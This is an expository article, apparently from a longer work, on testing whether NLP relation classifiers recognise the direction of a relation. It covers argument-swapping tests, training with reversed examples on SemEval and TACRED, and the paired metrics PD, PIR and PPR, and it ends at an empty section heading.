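# Reversing the arguments: how to test whether a text classifier knows which way a relation runs

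## Relations, direction and what a test can reverse

In relation classification, a task in natural language processing, a program reads a sentence with two marked entities and picks, from a fixed list, the label that names the relation between them. Its main use is filling databases with facts from text, such as who founded a company, where someone was born or what caused an accident. Most relations on these label lists run one way. If Jack is the father of Jackson, Jackson is not the father of Jack, so a database that swaps the two names is wrong. A reversal test swaps the two arguments of a relation and checks whether the program's answer changes as the relation requires.

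*Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations?* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the task with the sentence "Jack is the father of Jackson". The input is this sentence with entity markers, which are extra tokens placed around each name. One pair marks Jack as e1, and the other marks Jackson as e2. The classifier computes a probability for every label on its list and returns the most probable one. The right label here is Father-Child(e1,e2), which means that e1 is the father and e2 the child. Researchers also call e1 and e2 the subject and object of the relation, or its head and tail.

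Word distances and placeholders can also convey the roles. Yu and Jiang (2016), in *Pairwise Relation Classification with Mirror Instances and a Combined Convolutional Neural Network*, gave their network each word's distances from e1 and e2. In their sentence "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", where burst is e1 and pressure is e2, the distances for "caused" are 3 and −4. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, also used such distances, and replaced each entity with a placeholder giving its type and role (person and subject, say), partly to keep the network from fitting its predictions to particular names. Under any of these schemes, a tester can swap the roles without changing the wording of the sentence.

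### Kinds of relation

A relation is symmetric if it holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B, as with sibling and spouse. A relation is asymmetric if holding from A to B rules out holding from B to A, as with father, or with being a component of something. Every relation also has a converse (or inverse), which holds from B to A exactly when the original holds from A to B. Child is the converse of parent, and a symmetric relation is its own converse.

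Many ordinary verbs are neither symmetric nor asymmetric. "Sean is hurting Ethan" leaves open whether Ethan is also hurting Sean, whereas "Jack is the father of Jackson" rules out the reverse. This difference matters less for a classifier, whose job is to report what the sentence supports, because neither sentence supports the reversed claim. The literature on classifiers tends to call both kinds of relation asymmetric.

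### Two ways to label direction

*SemEval-2010 Task 8* (Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues, 2010), a public contest whose dataset researchers still use, puts the direction of a relation in its label. It has nine relations between common nouns: Cause-Effect, Instrument-Agency, Product-Producer, Content-Container, Entity-Origin, Entity-Destination, Component-Whole, Member-Collection and Message-Topic. A tenth label, Other, covers the rest. The dataset has 10,717 sentences, 8,000 of them for training, and contestants had to predict both the relation and its direction. The distinctions between relations can be fine. The annotators labeled "When I came, the apples were already put in the basket" as Content-Container(e1,e2), but "Then, the apples were quickly put in the basket" as Entity-Destination(e1,e2).

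Classifiers for this data usually give each direction of a relation its own class. With K asymmetric relations and Other, that makes 2K+1 classes, or 19 for SemEval, the number Zhang and colleagues also list. Yu and Jiang give the general formula as 2K+L, where L is the number of labels without a direction. ACE-2005, an older news dataset, has five asymmetric relations, one symmetric relation (a personal or social tie) and None, which makes 12 classes. A designer can instead predict the relation in one step and its direction in another. Two of the ten SemEval teams did this and finished first and sixth, so the split alone did little to determine a team's rank.

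TACRED, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues released in 2017, has 106,264 examples from newswire and web text, 41 named relations and the label no_relation. Each label names a relation from the subject to the object, without an (e1,e2) or (e2,e1) marker, so a relation in the other direction needs its own name. In a sentence about Irene Morgan Kirkaldy, "who was born and reared in Baltimore", Kirkaldy is the subject, Baltimore is the object and the label is per:city_of_birth.

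Only some of TACRED's relations have a converse among its labels. The labels per:children and per:parents are converses, and Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, identify org:members and org:subsidiaries as the inverses of org:member_of and org:parents. But they also point out that a TACRED subject is always a person or an organisation. Baltimore cannot be a subject, so no label can express the relation from Baltimore to Kirkaldy. For the same reason, every relation whose object is a date, a job title, a religion or a cause of death lacks a converse.

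A tester who derives the answer for a reversed example from the original label inherits any mistake in that label. For *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020), trained linguists rechecked the test examples that at least half of 49 models had got wrong, and changed the label on 49.9% of them. On its page for the dataset, Stanford now tells users to consider the corrected labels. Stoica and colleagues re-annotated the whole dataset and disagreed with the original labels on 23.9% of sentences. They also merged org:parents into org:member_of, and org:subsidiaries into org:members, because a single sentence seldom shows whether one organisation joined another by choice or belongs to it. This leaves one pair of converse labels between organisations instead of two.

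### What an ordinary score leaves out

In a classifier with 19 outputs, Cause-Effect(e1,e2) and Cause-Effect(e2,e1) are separate labels, no more closely related to each other than either is to Message-Topic(e1,e2). Yu and Jiang objected to this. The burst sentence is a training example for only one of the two labels, although it is an example of the other when read from pressure to burst. Yu and Jiang's remedy was to train on reversed copies. Lyu and colleagues go further and write that, with two separate labels, "the directionality of relations is lost".

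A 19-way classifier has to choose between the two directions, and a wrong choice lowers its score. But the ordinary test never compares a sentence with its own reversal, because each sentence occurs in the test set with its marks in only one order. In Yu and Jiang's description of the task, e1 always comes before e2 in the sentence, so the words "has been caused by" between the two entities are enough to establish that e2 is the cause. A program that could locate the two entities but could not tell an e1 marker from an e2 marker would therefore score no lower on such a test.

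The usual summary score cannot reveal this. For a given label, precision is the share of the program's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program answers Cause-Effect 20 times and is right 16 times, while the test set contains 32 true cases. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1, which Zhang and colleagues report for TACRED, pools the counts across labels before calculating the score. The official SemEval score is a macro-F1 over the nine relations. It counts the right relation in the wrong direction as an error and leaves Other out of the average. Because it scores each example separately, two programs can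 have the same macro-F1 even if one answers reversed sentences correctly and the other repeats the answers it gave to the originals. This is why Lyu and colleagues devised separate metrics for paired examples.

Errors of direction turn up in ordinary testing. Alt and colleagues sorted 1,017 test examples on which the most common answer of their 49 models was wrong. In 25 of them, the answer would have been right with head and tail exchanged. In one, a boy has been on safari with his father Patrick, and the predicted label makes Patrick the boy's child. In 646 others, the models wrongly predicted no_relation. The low count of 25 is weak evidence that the models handle direction well, because this error can occur only where TACRED has labels for both directions, which it lacks for most relations.

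### Three things to reverse

A tester can swap the entity markers in an unchanged sentence, rewrite the sentence, or reverse only the question or definition given to the model. After the change, the right answer may be a flipped label (the same relation in the other direction, or its converse), a negative label such as no_relation, or the same label. The following cases show the right answers for "Jack is the father of Jackson", with Jack as e1 and Jackson as e2.

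| What the tester reverses | Input after the reversal | Right answer | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marks | Same sentence; Jackson is e1, Jack is e2 | Father-Child(e2,e1) | Flipped label |
| The words, with each mark following its name | "Jackson is the father of Jack"; Jack is still e1 | Father-Child(e2,e1) | Flipped label |
| The words, with each mark keeping its place | "Jackson is the father of Jack"; Jackson is e1 | Father-Child(e1,e2) | No change |
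| The question | Same sentence; "Is Jackson the father of Jack?" | No | Negative answer |
| The definition | Same sentence and marks; Father-Child(x,y) now means that y is the father of x | Father-Child(e2,e1) | Flipped label |

Exchanging the marks is the cleanest of these operations because it changes only the roles, leaving the sentence grammatical and the facts it reports the same. The right answer then depends on the label list. SemEval has a label for each direction, so the answer is the flipped label. In TACRED, the answer would be per:children with Jack as subject and the converse label, per:parents, with Jackson as subject. If the list had per:children but not per:parents, the right answer for the reversed example would be no_relation. If the sentence said Jack and Jackson were brothers, the answer would be per:siblings in both directions. Other also stays Other in Lyu and colleagues'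 reversed test set, since a pair outside the nine relations is outside them in either direction.

Reversals whose correct answer is no_relation need some caution, because a classifier can get them right just by favoring that label. On the original TACRED test set, a program that always answered no_relation would be right on 12,184 of 15,509 examples, and training on such data seems to push models toward the same answer. Stoica and colleagues looked at 2,788 sentences that one model, SpanBERT, got wrong after training on the original labels and right after training on theirs. In 84.6% of these, the error was a mistaken no_relation, which they attribute mainly to the excess of negative examples. A model with this bias will pass many no_relation reversals without using the direction, but it is less likely to get a flipped label right by accident.

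Entity types can also give the answer away. If the subject is a city and the object is a person, a rule that checks only types can reject per:city_of_birth. The informative reversals are between entities of the same type, such as two people or two organisations, where, as Alt and colleagues note, labels such as org:parents and org:subsidiaries may be distinguishable only from the context.

In *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*, Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021) swapped the words for two entities only when both were of the same type. Their models receive no entity marks, so they have to find the entities themselves and output triples of head, relation and tail. One original sentence describes John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated President Lincoln, as an actor. After the swap it becomes "President Lincoln, who assassinated John Wilkes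 Booth, was an actor", and the right output is (President Lincoln, Kill, John Wilkes Booth). The new sentence is historically false, and the true triple was in the training data. The test therefore creates a conflict between the sentence's meaning and what the model learned in training, which swapping marks does not.

After the swap, the F1 of SpERT, which learns to find entities and relations jointly, fell from 86.2 to 35.0 on sentences with the relation Kill. It scored 57.8 on the old triple, which the sentence no longer supported. PURE, which finds the entities first and then classifies the relation with markers around them, fell from 84.1 to 52.3 and scored only 14.3 on the old triple. Taillé and colleagues interpret this as the models retaining facts from training, and allow that the pretrained language model inside each system may also be a source. The experiment covers two relations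 in one dataset. In the other relation, Located in, the heads are mostly cities and the tails mostly countries, so a swap also produces an unusual kind of sentence.

Reversing the question suits models that take plain-language instructions. The answer in the table is no because the names are swapped while the relation stays the same. If the tester also replaces the relation with its converse and asks whether Jackson is a child of Jack, the two changes cancel and the answer is yes again. The passive voice also cancels a swap, so "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" have the same answer.

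### Behavioural testing

That last pair comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing the behaviour of language models. The idea is from software engineering, where behavioural or black-box testing means checking a system's outputs against its inputs without knowing its internal structure. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples aimed at one ability. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the output. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction or to a known label. The last two compare outputs with each other, so they can run on unlabelled data. In these terms, reversing a symmetric relation is an invariance test, and reversing an asymmetric one is a directional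 expectation test.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested argument order with minimum functionality tests on a different task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Their RoBERTa model, a pretrained language model tuned for this task, was 91.3% accurate on the standard data. It failed every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which differ in meaning. It also failed every pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which mean the same thing. A model that treated every change of order as a change of meaning would have passed the first test, and one that ignored the order of the names would have passed the second.

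## Reversed and mirrored examples in training, 2015 to 2018

Researchers trained relation classifiers on reversed examples several years before they used such examples as a test. They wanted higher scores on ordinary test sets, and reversing a labelled sentence gave them an extra training example without new annotation. They disagreed about how to label the reversed copy. If a singer causes a commotion, the same pair with the commotion first could be labelled as no relation or as Cause-Effect running the other way.

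### The reversed path as a negative example

Kun Xu, Feng and colleagues (2015) took the first option in *Semantic Relation Classification via Convolutional Neural Networks with Simple Negative Sampling*. To remove clauses that are irrelevant to the relation, they parse the sentence into a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and keep only the shortest path between the two nouns. In their example, a singer "who performed three of the nominated songs" also caused a commotion on the red carpet. The path runs from "singer" through "caused" to "commotion" and leaves out the clause about the songs. If two nouns are arguments of the same verb, the shortest path passes through that verb, so it usually keeps the words that state the relation.

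A convolutional neural network then turns each word, grammatical label and arrow in the path into a vector, computes features over a sliding window of three vectors, and keeps the highest value of each feature along the path. It uses these values to calculate a probability for every relation.

The network can read a path in either direction. The path from singer to commotion is labeled Cause-Effect. Kun Xu and colleagues add the reverse path, from commotion to singer, as a second training example and label it Other. They call this method negative sampling. Because the order of the path now shows the relation's direction, the classifier needs only one label per relation, which reduces the SemEval labels from 19 to 10.

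At test time the input does not mark which noun is the relation's subject, so the program classifies both paths. If both predictions are Other, the answer is Other. Otherwise, it is the named relation with the highest probability, in the direction of the path that produced it. Suppose the network predicts Cause-Effect with probability 0.7 from singer to commotion, and Message-Topic with probability 0.4 from commotion to singer. The answer is Cause-Effect, with the singer as the cause.

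This rule favors named relations over Other. If one path predicts Other with probability 0.9 and the second path predicts Cause-Effect with probability 0.4, the rule chooses Cause-Effect. *End-to-End Relation Extraction using LSTMs on Sequences and Tree Structures* (Miwa and Bansal, 2016) and *A Walk-based Model on Entity Graphs for Relation Extraction* (2019) use a similar rule when their predictions for the two directions disagree.

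### What knowing the direction is worth

Kun Xu and colleagues began with a pilot on development data held back from the training set. In the first setting, the network received no information about which noun was the subject of the relation and read every path from e1 to e2. Its F1 was 79.3. In the second, the training paths ran from subject to object, but the network still did not receive the roles for the test sentences, and F1 rose to 81.3. In the third, it received the roles in both training and testing, and F1 was 89.2.

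The last two settings have the same training, so the 7.9-point difference between them comes from the test input alone. A program given the roles only has to recognise the relation and cannot get the direction wrong. Without the roles, it must also work out the direction, which lowers its score by 7.9 points, about two-fifths of the distance from 81.3 to a perfect score. Some of the added errors may be wrong relations rather than right relations in the wrong direction, since a path read backwards may resemble some other relation. These errors, too, arise only because the program is not told which way to read the path.

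Kun Xu and colleagues then compared two kinds of negative example on the same data. Without negative examples, F1 was 81.3, as in the pilot's second setting. Adding 8,000 random sentences from the New York Times raised it to 83.5. Adding 6,586 reversed paths instead, one for each training example with a named relation, raised it to 85.4. Unrelated sentences could therefore provide 2.2 points of the 4.1-point gain, and the other 1.9 were specific to reversal. The reversed paths recovered about half of the 7.9 points attributed to direction in the pilot.

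On the official test set, F1 rose from 81.9 to 84.0. With extra features from neighboring words and from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, it rose from 83.7 to 85.6. However, the system without negative examples used a separate label for each direction, so these gains reflect the change of labels as well as the added examples.

### Swapped paths with the inverse label

Yan Xu, Jia and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Relation Classification by Deep Recurrent Neural Networks with Data Augmentation*, gave reversed examples the inverse label. They did this to reduce overfitting, because 8,000 training sentences are few for a deep network. One example is "valuables were locked in a safe", labelled Content-Container(e1,e2). They split the shortest path between the two nouns at "locked", where the branches from the nouns meet. The left sub-path runs from "valuables" to "locked",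 and the right one from "locked" to "safe". Swapping the sub-paths puts "safe" first and changes the label to Container-Content.

The network trains on both versions. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the quantity it minimises is

J(left, right, r) + J(right, left, r⁻¹)

summed over the training examples. J is the usual classification loss, r is the original label and r⁻¹ is its inverse.

Reversing the examples of the nine directed relations raised F1 from 84.16 to 86.10. Reversing the examples labelled Other as well gave 83.43, and reversing only the Other examples gave 83.01, both lower than with no reversal. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2016), in *Bidirectional Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network for Relation Classification*, found the same pattern with a network that processes the path forwards and backwards. It scored 82.4 with forward paths only, 81.2 when they added the inverse of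 every path, and 84.9 when they added inverses only for the directed relations.

Both groups blame noise, since Other is a mixture of many different relations. Another possible explanation is that, if only named relations appear in reversed form, that form is evidence against Other, to the extent that the network can recognise it. The official F1 leaves Other out of its average, so a bias toward named relations lowers the score less than it would if Other counted too. Yan Xu and colleagues also used only the swapped version of each test sentence for their final answers, because that worked best on their validation data. In training, the network had never seen an Other example in that form. Neither group ran an experiment that separates the two explanations.

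### Classifying an example together with its mirror

In the method of Yu and Jiang, the reversed copy is called a mirror instance. Kun Xu and colleagues had reversed the whole path, and Yu and Jiang thought that a fully reversed path or sentence would be unnatural. They leave the words where they are and exchange only each word's distances from e1 and e2. One network classifies the original and another classifies the mirror. The final probability of a label k is a weighted average:

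P(k) = s × P₁(k, original) + (1 − s) × P₂(reverse of k, mirror)

The weight s lies between 0 and 1, and the program learns a separate value for each label. In the example of the burst caused by pressure, the formula averages the first network's probability for Effect-Cause with the second network's probability for Cause-Effect. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9 and s is 0.5, the result is 0.7. Training penalises errors in each separate prediction and in the average.

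On SemEval this raised F1 from 83.20 to 84.23, mostly by improving recall. Dropping half of the mirrored examples labelled Other raised F1 further to 84.96, consistent with the trouble that label had caused elsewhere. On ACE-2005, Yu and Jiang trained on news and tested on other kinds of text. F1 rose from 63.4 to 64.9 on broadcast conversation and from 55.4 to 57.5 on telephone calls, but only from 54.4 to 54.7 on weblogs.

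This gain may have little to do with direction. e1 always comes first in the original sentences and e2 always comes first in the mirrored ones, so each network is trained on only one order of the marks and never has to distinguish them. Averaging two separately trained classifiers also often helps regardless of direction.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relation Classification Using Selective Attention and Symmetrical Directional Instances*, came close to this conclusion about a similar system. They started from the observation that existing classifiers give inconsistent answers when given the same sentence in both directions. For "Financial stress is one of the main causes of divorce", a classifier gave Cause-Effect with stress as e1. With divorce as e1, it gave an unrelated label instead of Effect-Cause. The paper describes this example twice and names a different wrong label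 each time. The example shows that the problem exists, but the paper gives no figure for how often it happens.

They addressed this by combining the two readings. A weighted average of the two predictions raised F1 from 82.1 to 83.5, while merging the features before classification left it slightly below 82.1. They attribute the improvement to combining two classifiers trained on different views of the same sentences. Averaging produces a single answer even when the classifiers disagree, so the higher F1 does not mean that either one became more consistent.

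Tan and colleagues also trained a single classifier on all 16,000 forward and backward examples. It did about as well as "throwing dice", which they attributed to near-identical inputs having different labels. But when Yan Xu and colleagues trained one network on both orders, its score went up, and the BERT models that Lyu and colleagues later trained on paired examples handled both directions well. The problem is therefore not a general one, and probably had to do with the particular network Tan and colleagues used or the way they trained it.

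Rotsztejn, Hollenstein and Zhang (2018), in *ETH-DS3Lab at SemEval-2018 Task 7*, used reversal to remove direction from the problem. In one part of this contest on scientific text, the organisers told contestants which relations ran backwards. The team reversed the word order of those sentences in both training and testing, so every relation ran forwards and six labels were enough. The reversed sentences were not grammatical English, but F1 rose by about 2 points. This is close to the third setting of the 2015 pilot, where the program is given the roles. In another part, contestants had to find the direction themselves. When the team classified each sentence there in both word orders and merged the predictions, F1 was 3.4 points lower.

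### What a negative label and a flipped label teach

In the sentence about the singer, let singer be e1 and commotion e2. Under either approach, the original example teaches the network that the singer is the cause. After the swap, the example gets Other as its negative label or Cause-Effect(e2,e1) as its flipped label. Other puts the pair in the same class as two nouns that have no listed relation.

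A network can answer Other using any feature that separates reversed inputs from ordinary ones. For example, the reversed path starts at the object of "caused" and ends at its subject, which no correctly ordered Cause-Effect path does. The network can reject the input on that basis without identifying the relation. To answer Cause-Effect(e2,e1), it has to identify both the relation and its direction.

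A network can still learn flipped labels from entity types alone. People cause events more often than events cause people, so the network could predict the right direction for both versions of an example without using the grammar.

Yu and Jiang also objected that negative labels bias the classifier toward Other and so reduce the recall of named relations. The numbers in the 2015 paper make this plausible. If 6,586 of the 8,000 training examples have a named relation, adding a reversed path for each one raises the share of Other from about 18% to about 55%. The rule for combining predictions counters this bias, since it returns Other only when both paths are classified as Other. Yu and Jiang did not train their own network with negative labels for comparison.

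Lee, Dernoncourt and Szolovits (2017), in *MIT at SemEval-2017 Task 10*, made such a comparison, using one network and several ways of labelling. Their data came from scientific articles and had only a few hundred training examples for each relation. The asymmetric relation was Hyponym-of, which holds from dog to animal because a dog is a kind of animal. For the flipped label they added its converse, Hypernym-of. The scores below are for Hyponym-of on development data, averaged over ten runs. In each case the network was tested on both argument orders.

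| Training examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order only | 19.3 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| Both orders, reversed one labelled None | 43.1 | 12.7 | 19.6 |
| Both orders, reversed one labelled Hypernym-of | 48.2 | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| Order of appearance in the text, labelled Hyponym-of or Hypernym-of | 37.2 | 21.8 | 27.4 |

Negative labels more than doubled precision but hardly changed recall, while flipped labels improved both. Yu and Jiang were therefore right that training with negative labels finds fewer true cases than training with flipped labels, although recall did not fall below its level without any reversed examples. In the last row, the network was trained on each pair only once, and its F1 was almost as high as with both orders. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from having a label for the other direction, and little from the doubled data.

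Synonym-of is symmetric, so the reversed copy of an example keeps its label under every scheme. Adding these copies to the correct-order examples raised F1 from 70.3 to 78.8 in the run where reversed hyponyms were labeled as negatives. Lee and colleagues suggest that F1 had been lower because the training data never included synonyms in the other order.

With more training data and a different network, the choice of label mattered much less. On SemEval development data, Miwa and Bansal got an F1 of 84.3 with examples in left-to-right order only, 84.8 with reversed pairs as negatives, and 85.1 with both directions labelled. They describe the differences as small and note that Kun Xu and colleagues had found a significant gain from negatives.

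Researchers still train language models in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) trains a model on most facts in both directions, to teach it that the relation is reversible. It then tests whether the model can reverse facts that appeared in training in only one direction.

Developers judged the classifiers from 2015 to 2018 by F1 on ordinary test sets, so these classifiers were not tested in a comparable way. Lyu and colleagues write that the negative examples of Kun Xu and colleagues inspired their work. Lyu's group changed the label of the reversed example from negative to flipped and moved it into the test set.

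## Relation Direction Recognition: paired test sets and three metrics

Lyu and colleagues released their test, Relation Direction Recognition, as a preprint in 2021 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computational Intelligence* in 2022. The tester runs a trained classifier on an ordinary test set and on a reversed copy of it, then compares the answers pair by pair.

### The reversed copy

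Test set A is the ordinary SemEval test set of 2,717 sentences. Test set B has the same sentences with e1 and e2 exchanged and the labels flipped. In an example sentence from a poster by Hendrickx and colleagues, people in Hawaii are feeling aftershocks from a powerful earthquake. "Aftershocks" is e1 and "earthquake" is e2. The earthquake is the cause, so the label is Cause-Effect(e2,e1). In test set B, "earthquake" is e1, "aftershocks" is e2, and the label is Cause-Effect(e1,e2).

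A lookup table can flip the labels, so nobody has to annotate B. In the list that Lyu and colleagues published online, Other is 0, and the two directions of each relation have consecutive numbers from 1 to 18. For example, Message-Topic(e1,e2) is 1 and Message-Topic(e2,e1) is 2. Flipping swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and leaves 0 unchanged.

Any wrong label in A also carries over to B, so a classifier that classifies the mislabelled sentence correctly loses the point in both sets. Hendrickx and colleagues had two people label each candidate sentence, and their agreement ranged from 58% for Entity-Origin to 96% for Content-Container. The annotators then settled their disagreements or dropped the sentence, but some mistakes probably remained.

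Exchanging the marks also changes how often each label occurs. *A Pytorch Implementation of BERT-based Relation Classification*, a public code repository, includes the official SemEval scorer's output for one run, which lists the number of test sentences for each label. Entity-Destination(e1,e2) has 291 and Entity-Destination(e2,e1) has one. In the same order, the counts are 32 and 201 for Member-Collection, and 22 and 134 for Instrument-Agency. B swaps the counts within each pair, so Entity-Destination(e2,e1) is the right answer 291 times. The training sentences come from the same collection and are probably just as unbalanced. A classifier that can tell the two marks apart may still do badly on those 291 sentences because it has hardly ever seen their label.

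### Three metrics

Performance Difference (PD) is the gap between the scores on the two sets:

PD = |F(A) − F(B)|

F is the macro-F1. PD is 0 if the classifier does equally well on both sets, and large if it does well on only one.

Both remaining metrics count pairs. For pair i, aᵢ is the classifier's answer in A and bᵢ is its answer in B. The right label is yᵢ in A and its flipped version, yᵢ⁻¹, in B. N is the number of pairs.

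Predictive Immobility Rate (PIR) looks for answers that stay put when they should change. If the classifier scores higher on A than on B,

PIR = (number of pairs with aᵢ = bᵢ = yᵢ) / (number of pairs with aᵢ = yᵢ)

PIR takes the pairs that the classifier gets right on its better set and measures the share for which it gives the same answer on the other set. That repeated answer is always wrong, because the right label has flipped. Starting from correct answers limits PIR to sentences whose relation the classifier evidently recognised. For example, PIR excludes a pair if the classifier mistakes a cause for a container in both versions. If B is the better set, A and B swap places in the formula.

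Paired Predictive Rate (PPR) is the share of pairs that the classifier gets right in both sets:

PPR = (number of pairs with aᵢ = yᵢ and bᵢ = yᵢ⁻¹) / N

A good classifier has a PD and a PIR near 0 and a PPR near 1.

PIR and PPR leave out the 454 pairs labelled Other, so N is 2,263. These pairs keep the label Other after the exchange, so a classifier should give the same answer both times. If they counted, a perfect classifier would have a PIR of 454/2,717, or about 17%, instead of 0, and a program that answered Other to everything would have a PPR of about 17% instead of 0. A tester using another dataset would also have to leave out symmetric relations such as sibling, for the same reason.

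Other still has some effect on PD. Macro-F1 omits Other from its average, but labeling an Other sentence as Cause-Effect lowers the precision for Cause-Effect. PD also gives each relation equal weight, while PIR and PPR give each pair equal weight, so frequent relations count for more in PIR and PPR.

### Six classifiers and ten pairs

Idealised classifiers help show what each metric can detect. Suppose there are ten Cause-Effect pairs. In A, e1 comes before e2 in every sentence, and five sentences are labelled (e1,e2) and five (e2,e1). All the classifiers below recognise Cause-Effect every time, except one that fails to recognise it in B.

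With a single relation that the classifier always recognises, F1 equals accuracy, because an error of direction lowers precision and recall equally.

| Classifier | Right on A | Right on B | PD | PIR | PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the direction | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers (e1,e2) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the marks and takes the earlier noun as e1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
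| Guesses the direction by tossing a coin | about 5 | about 5 | near 0 | near 0.5 | near 0.25 |
| Tracks the direction in A, gives a third label in B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the opposite direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The coin's values in the table are the ones the metrics approach as the number of pairs grows. With only ten pairs, luck alone produces an average PD of about 0.18.

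PD is 0 for a perfect classifier, but also for one that always answers (e1,e2) and one that is wrong every time, so a low PD means little without the two scores it is calculated from. PD also depends on how the labels are distributed. Always answering (e1,e2) gives a PD of 0 here because A has five sentences for each direction. On the real SemEval test set, a program that always recognised the relation and always answered (e1,e2) would have a macro-F1 of about 57 on A and 43 on B, and a PD of 13 points.

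A slightly more sophisticated program could always give each relation its more common direction, such as (e1,e2) for Entity-Destination and (e2,e1) for Member-Collection. Based on the test counts, it would be right on 1,679 of the 2,263 sentences in A, or 74%, without using the marks or identifying which noun is the cause. Its PD would be about 51 points, its PIR 1 and its PPR 0.

Even a large PD depends on which version of each sentence the tester puts in which set. If the tester moved the reversed versions of five pairs into A and their originals into B, the program that takes the earlier noun as e1 would be right half the time on each set, and its PD would fall from 1 to 0. Its PPR would stay at 0 and its PIR at 1, because it gives the same answer to both versions of a sentence no matter which set they are in.

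PIR identifies classifiers that repeat their answers, but it gives a classifier that switches to a third label in B the same score as a perfect one. A change from Cause-Effect to Message-Topic still counts as a change, even though the new label is wrong. For a classifier that always gives the opposite direction, PIR is 0/0, because it has no right answers on either set. PIR can also be based on very few pairs. A classifier that is right on two sentences out of a hundred, and repeats both answers, has a PIR of 1.

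PPR is the hardest of the three metrics to score well on by accident, because a high PPR requires the right relation and the right direction in both versions of a sentence. The two versions have different correct labels, so a program that ignores the marks has a PPR of exactly 0. A program that recognises every relation but guesses the direction has a PPR of about 0.25. A PPR of 0 doesn't show why a program failed, since four quite different failures in the table all produce it.

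Lyu and colleagues recommend PPR for classifiers that recognise direction well, because the PD and PIR of such classifiers are too close to 0 to tell them apart. For weak classifiers they suggest using PD and PIR as well. The idealised cases support this advice, though PD and PIR can also be close to 0 when a classifier is hopeless.

### What the two accuracies imply about PPR

Often a tester knows how many sentences a classifier got right in each set, but not which ones. This already restricts PPR. Let p be the share of the N pairs that it gets right in A, and q the share in B. A pair that is right in both sets is right in each, so PPR cannot exceed the smaller of p and q. The classifier misses a share 1 − p in A and 1 − q in B. If no pair is missed twice, these add up, and the share with at least one mistake is 2 − p − q. It cannot be larger than that. Hence

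max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ PPR ≤ min(p, q)

When both accuracies are 0.95, PPR must be between 0.90 and 0.95, so measuring it adds little. When both are 0.5, PPR can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. A classifier that always answers (e1,e2) scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.25. A classifier scores 0.5 only if it gets both versions right for half of the sentences and both wrong for the rest.

PIR tightens the upper bound on PPR. If A is the better set, the classifier's prediction is right in A and unchanged in B for a share p × PIR of all pairs. None of these pairs can be right in both sets, so PPR is at most p × (1 − PIR).

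The accuracies in these formulas must cover the same pairs as PPR, and macro-F1 cannot replace them. In the repository's sample run, macro-F1 is 88.15, accuracy on all 2,717 sentences is 84.73%, and accuracy on the 2,263 sentences with a named relation is 89.66%. Such gaps explain how one of Lyu and colleagues' models could have a PPR of 91.43% and a macro-F1 below 91 on both sets.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out similar limits for contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical test examples whose right answers may differ. Their consistency is the share of groups in which a model gets every example right. For groups of two, this is the same as PPR. They show that a model with *a* right answers over *n* pairs gets both examples right in at least *a* − *n* pairs, or 0 if that is negative, and at most *a*/2, rounded down.

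In the toy example with five pairs, one model gets four of the ten answers right and another gets seven, but each gets both answers right in only two pairs. Two is the most pairs that four right answers can complete, while seven could have completed three.

They also propose a measure that takes the accuracy into account. Relative consistency is the probability that a random arrangement of the same number of right answers would complete no more pairs than the model did. The probability of exactly c complete pairs is

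P(c) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things out of n. The numerator chooses which pairs are complete, then which pairs have one right answer, then which member of each of those is right. The denominator counts every way to place a right answers among 2n examples.

For the classifier that always answers (e1,e2), n = 10, a = 10 and c = 0. Every pair must contain exactly one right answer, which happens in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 184,756 ways to distribute ten right answers over the 20 items. Its relative consistency is therefore 0.6%, so chance would rarely produce so few complete pairs at this accuracy. Three complete pairs at the same accuracy, an unremarkable result for the coin, would give 93%.

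Ranking models by PPR alone can hide such differences. Johnson and Marasović reanalysed published results for a grammatical parser and a reading-comprehension model with almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%. The parser had an accuracy of 55.3% and a relative consistency close to 0, while the reading model had an accuracy of 40.1% and a relative consistency of 97.8%.

Their calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult, which they acknowledge is false in practice. This is a serious problem for reversal tests, since classifiers are often much less accurate on B than on A. With 100 pairs, a classifier that gets 90 right in A and 30 right in B can have a PPR of at most 0.30. Even at that maximum, its relative consistency is only about 1%, because a random arrangement of 120 right answers would spread them more evenly over the two sets and complete about 36 pairs. When A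 and B differ this much, it is better to compare PPR with the bounds set by the two separate accuracies, or with their product, p × q (here 0.27), which is the value expected if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other.

### Pairs that flip but are wrong

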